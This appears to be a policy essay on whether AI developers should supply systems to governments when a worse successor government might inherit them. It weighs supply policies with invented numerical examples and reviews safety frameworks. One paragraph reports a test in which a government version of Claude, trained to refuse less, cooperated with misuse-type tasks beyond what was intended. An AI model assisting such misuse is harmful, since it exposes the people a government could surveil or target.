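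A supplier that permits only some uses still gives a good government most of what it wants, because most government work with AI is uncontroversial. A bad successor inherits the system with its limits and will try to get around them. This is easier if a competitor allows the uses that the first supplier forbids, since officials can use the competitor's system for those and keep the limited one for routine work.

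If the supplier can revoke access, a good government gets the full benefit, but the supplier may cut it off over something other than abuse. A bad successor keeps whatever officials copied before the cut-off, and it may hardly notice the loss if a competitor's product is already installed.

Supplying AI for any lawful use is the most convenient policy for a good government, but it also gives a bad successor the whole capability, restrained only by laws that the successor may be able to change. The policy also pressures competitors to drop their own limits, because a government that can buy one system without limits has little reason to accept them on another.

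Suppliers can combine these policies. OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, allows "all lawful purposes" but also explicitly forbids some uses and keeps the model in the cloud.

### What the parties have argued

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own people, but a government might get round them with AI tools because these need so few operators. Amodei added that some of the safeguards were "already gradually eroding in some democracies". His rule is to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

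Under this rule he rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds autonomous weapons and AI military strategy harder to judge because democracies could legitimately use both in their defence. He most fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also wants new laws. He wrote that the US government could probably record every conversation in public without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now transcribe the recordings and work out people's loyalties from them.

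Amodei's rule applies to uses of AI rather than to particular governments, which suits a supplier that cannot predict elections. But his remedies within democracies are mostly laws, oversight and norms, and a government whose safeguards are eroding is the least likely to keep them. These remedies also would not return a system that the supplier had already delivered.

A month later, Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why Anthropic would not allow two uses. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, an objection that applies whoever governs. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and proper guardrails don't yet exist. That limit could therefore lapse as the technology improves, and a later government might benefit. Anthropic had also cut off firms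 linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. It was already willing to refuse customers because of who controlled them, but it considered only their current controllers.

The Pentagon rejected any such limits from a supplier, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a commander cannot stop during an operation to ask whether a supplier approves. Amodei answered that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making". His answer is convincing for mass surveillance of Americans, which no battle abroad depends on, but less so for autonomous weapons, which a commander might want to use in the middle of a battle.

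The Pentagon's standard leaves the question of successors to Congress, the courts and future defence secretaries. One can accept that standard and still object to punishing a company that disagrees with it. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called the designation of Anthropic "massive overreach" and said it would hurt the military's access to the best technology.

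OpenAI based its case on democracy, arguing that the only good path "requires deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". It also wants the people defending the United States to have the best tools. It had earlier held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready, rather than to wait for a change of government. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. That would help constrain successors, who could not escape a limit by changing suppliers if every supplier imposed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

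Respect for the democratic process is a good reason to serve a government that the supplier would not have voted for, but not to serve one that is dismantling that process. OpenAI did not explain how it would tell the two kinds of government apart.

### Safety frameworks and changes of government

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and lists capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, among their shared components. A change of government does not alter what a model can do, so frameworks based on these thresholds tend not to cover such a change.

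Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive positions, and automated research. It mentions government as a place where misaligned AI might one day do damage, so the threat it describes there comes from the model rather than the government. An Anthropic officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the policy, which does not address who might later control a customer.

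OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A government could spy on its opponents for years without causing either. The manipulation category includes "election interference", which an incumbent could attempt as easily as a foreign power, but OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, also tracks what models can do.

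Similarly, under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google DeepMind considers a new assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". A change of user alone would not meet that test.

None of the three companies' frameworks lists a change of client government as a risk category or a reason to reassess a model. The companies can fairly reply that the frameworks cover catastrophes and that usage policies cover other harms. But usage policies set out what a customer may do, without accounting for who the customer will be in five years.

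Of the suppliers' safety frameworks, OpenAI's comes closest to having a place to consider a change of government. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Election dates are usually foreseeable, so OpenAI could include them without rewriting the framework. Microsoft's promise to review its national security customers when politics change goes further, but it isn't part of a safety framework.

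In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described testing a version of Claude Gov that it had trained to refuse less often in classified work. The model cooperated significantly more often than usual with tasks that would normally count as misuse, and in some cases its cooperation went beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic judged this relevant to misuse but not to the risk it was assessing, which was sabotage by the model itself. A bad successor to the present government would inherit this more compliant model rather than the one the public uses.

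### Two systems under the four policies

Suppose a supplier offers a government two systems that run on the same model. One helps officials decide benefits claims by searching a claimant's file for the relevant payslip or doctor's letter. The other analyses the movements of the whole population. It takes phone-location records, which are already for sale, links them to names, and shows where each person sleeps, works and meets others. Health officials could use it to trace an epidemic, and police to find missing people.

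The two systems differ in durability, generality and ease of repurposing:

- **Durability** is how long a system and its results stay useful. A search result has little further use once an official has decided the claim. A record of who attended a meeting can be useful for decades, so a successor also inherits what the location system found under earlier governments.
- **Generality** is the range of people and questions a system covers. The benefits search covers claimants and their entitlements. Location analysis covers everyone, including judges and journalists, and can answer almost any question about whom they know.
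- **Ease of repurposing** is how little a successor would have to change. To use the benefits search against opponents, officials would need engineers to open it to all files at once and connect it to a list of names. With location analysis, an official only has to enter the address of a party office instead of a hospital.

A capability's durability affects how likely it is to reach a bad successor, its generality affects how much harm that successor can do with it, and how easily it can be repurposed affects how soon the harm starts.

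The earlier two-period example can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose location analysis has the same figures as in that example, and the benefits search differs only in doing 20 units of harm under a bad government instead of 250. Suppose also that limits on use reduce the 10-unit benefit by a tenth. The new figures are invented too, but they show how the ranking changes.

| Policy | Benefits search, protection fails | Benefits search, protection works | Location analysis, protection fails | Location analysis, protection works |
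|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some uses only | 15.1 | 17.1 | −7.9 | 17.1 |
| Revocable supply | 17 | 19 | −6 | 19 |
| Any lawful use | 17 | 17 | −6 | −6 |

The benefits search is worth supplying under any of the three supply policies, even if the protection fails. Limits that work perfectly add only 0.1 units compared with supply for any lawful use, because their drawbacks are almost as large as the harm they prevent. Location analysis is worth supplying only if the protection is good enough. Limits would have to prevent about 32% of the expected harm to make limited supply better than refusal. The equivalent figure for withdrawal, calculated earlier, was 24%.

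Both protections are unusually weak for location analysis. Neither a trained refusal nor a classifier can reliably distinguish a search for visitors to a clinic from one for visitors to an opposition office, and officials can save the results before a cut-off. A supplier might do better to sell a narrower product that runs on the supplier's own computers, reports only totals for large areas and keeps no history. Health officials could still use it to track an epidemic, but it would be poorly suited to tracking individuals. Totals can still be misused, as census counts were against Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

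The benefits search can do harm even though it is meant to help people. Benefits files contain addresses and medical details, and ICE has used such addresses from Medicaid records. If the supplier lets officials search every file at once and export the results, the product is much closer to the location system. Because the model is the same in both cases, a supplier has to apply the three tests to the installed system and its data.

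### If a competitor would sell instead

The most common objection to refusal is that a competitor will fill the gap. This is largely true of AI models, since the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. O'Brien and Toropin report that Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Developers reason similarly about safety. Google DeepMind considers that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

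But if a competitor would supply an equivalent system, the government also loses very little when a supplier refuses. The objection therefore weakens the public case for selling as much as the case for refusing, and leaves mainly the supplier's own profit at stake. In the example, suppose profit makes up one of the ten units of benefit in each period. If the supplier sells the location system irreversibly, it gains an expected 1.9 units and the public loses 7.9. If a competitor had an 80% chance of selling the same thing anyway, the supplier is responsible for only a fifth of the public's loss, or about 1.6 units. That is less than the supplier's gain of 1.9, so the sale now looks worthwhile, but only if the supplier counts its own profit.

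The objection that a competitor would sell anyway is more persuasive when the competitor's terms would be worse. A supplier that insists on limits and runs the model itself may do some good by taking the contract, as long as its system replaces the competitor's. If the agency buys from both, as the Pentagon now does with AI models, most of that benefit disappears.

The strength of the objection also depends on the product. Palantir would probably have delayed ICE much longer by refusing to build the agency's deportation platform than one of several model developers would have by refusing to supply a model.

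Suppliers can also make their restraint conditional on their competitors' restraint. Anthropic promises that if all its competitors with highly capable models can show strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying its own development if necessary. Developers could similarly promise not to sell AI for tracking whole populations as long as the others also refuse. An agreement among competitors not to sell might break competition law, so a statute that bound all of them would be safer.

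### Whether the argument proves too much

Almost everything a democracy buys can pass to a bad successor government, including rifles, radar and tax computers. If that were enough to rule out a sale, nobody could arm a democracy. This is a strong objection to Zimmermann's rule against technologies useful to a police state, but a much weaker objection to requiring suppliers to consider who might later hold the technology and weigh that risk against the benefits.

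The three tests also separate most weapons from mass surveillance. An air-defence missile may last for decades, but it has one main use and cannot find a journalist's source. Rifles are durable and easy to turn on a crowd, but each one needs a soldier willing to fire it. Autonomous weapons would remove that protection. Tax records do badly on all three tests, yet governments keep them because a modern state could not function without them. Doing badly on the tests is therefore a reason to demand large benefits and strong protections, but it does not by itself rule out a sale.

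The objection is partly right, because a supplier could use a vague fear of successors to justify refusing anything it dislikes. A supplier that refuses should at least be able to name the misuse it fears and the steps a successor would have to take to carry it out.

### Good successors and the cost of a weak state

Good governments also inherit AI systems, and will usually hold them for longer than bad ones. If the yearly risk of a bad government is 2%, and a bad government stays in power once it arrives, a system that runs for ten years will spend about nine of them under good governments, on average. A supplier that refuses to provide the system gives up nine years of benefit to prevent one year of harm, which makes sense only if a bad year does at least roughly nine times as much harm as a good year does good. In the example, which uses five-year periods, the ratio of harm to good is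 25 for location analysis and 2 for the benefits search.

People suffer when a state lacks a useful tool, including claimants who wait months for money and victims of attacks that better analysis might have prevented. Their suffering is as real as that of the dissidents a bad government would watch, but it is easier to overlook because nobody can show which attack a missing system would have stopped.

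A good successor can usually buy the system later, but nobody can undo an imprisonment or a killing. This is a fair reply when the agency has time to buy and install the system, but not at the start of an epidemic or a war, when a delay of several months may cause many deaths.

Rival autocracies could also gain if democracies go without AI. Amodei fears that the leading country could use each generation of AI to build the next, so that others might never catch up. This is a strong reason to supply tools for cyberdefence and foreign intelligence, but a weak reason to supply tools for tracking a democracy's own population. The two kinds of tool overlap, because a system that translates intercepted foreign messages can also translate domestic ones. A supplier may decide that the foreign threat justifies the sale, but the system will still pass to the next government.

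### Who should decide

The Pentagon's objection can also apply to future voters. If they elect a government that promises stricter immigration enforcement, a company that withheld the tools years earlier has made part of their decision for them. Amodei concedes that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state and lists them among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power.

But a company that declines to sell is not governing, because the government can buy from someone else, build its own system or change the law. Amodei accepted the Pentagon's right to choose other contractors. This argument is weaker when a supplier is hard to replace, as Anthropic was for a few months.

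The objection applies most strongly to revocable supply, the option that scores best in the arithmetic. A government can plan around a refusal or a published limit, but a supplier that can withdraw a system keeps that power for as long as the system runs, and could threaten to use it in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The supplier could reduce this danger by publishing its grounds for withdrawal in advance and choosing ones that outsiders can check, such as a cancelled election or defiance of a final court order.

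Future voters also need to be able to remove the government they elect. A system that helps an incumbent spy on the opposition may take more choices away from them than a company's refusal to supply it would. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend when misuse would damage elections, courts or the press, and hardest when the company's only objection is that it dislikes a lawful policy voters chose.
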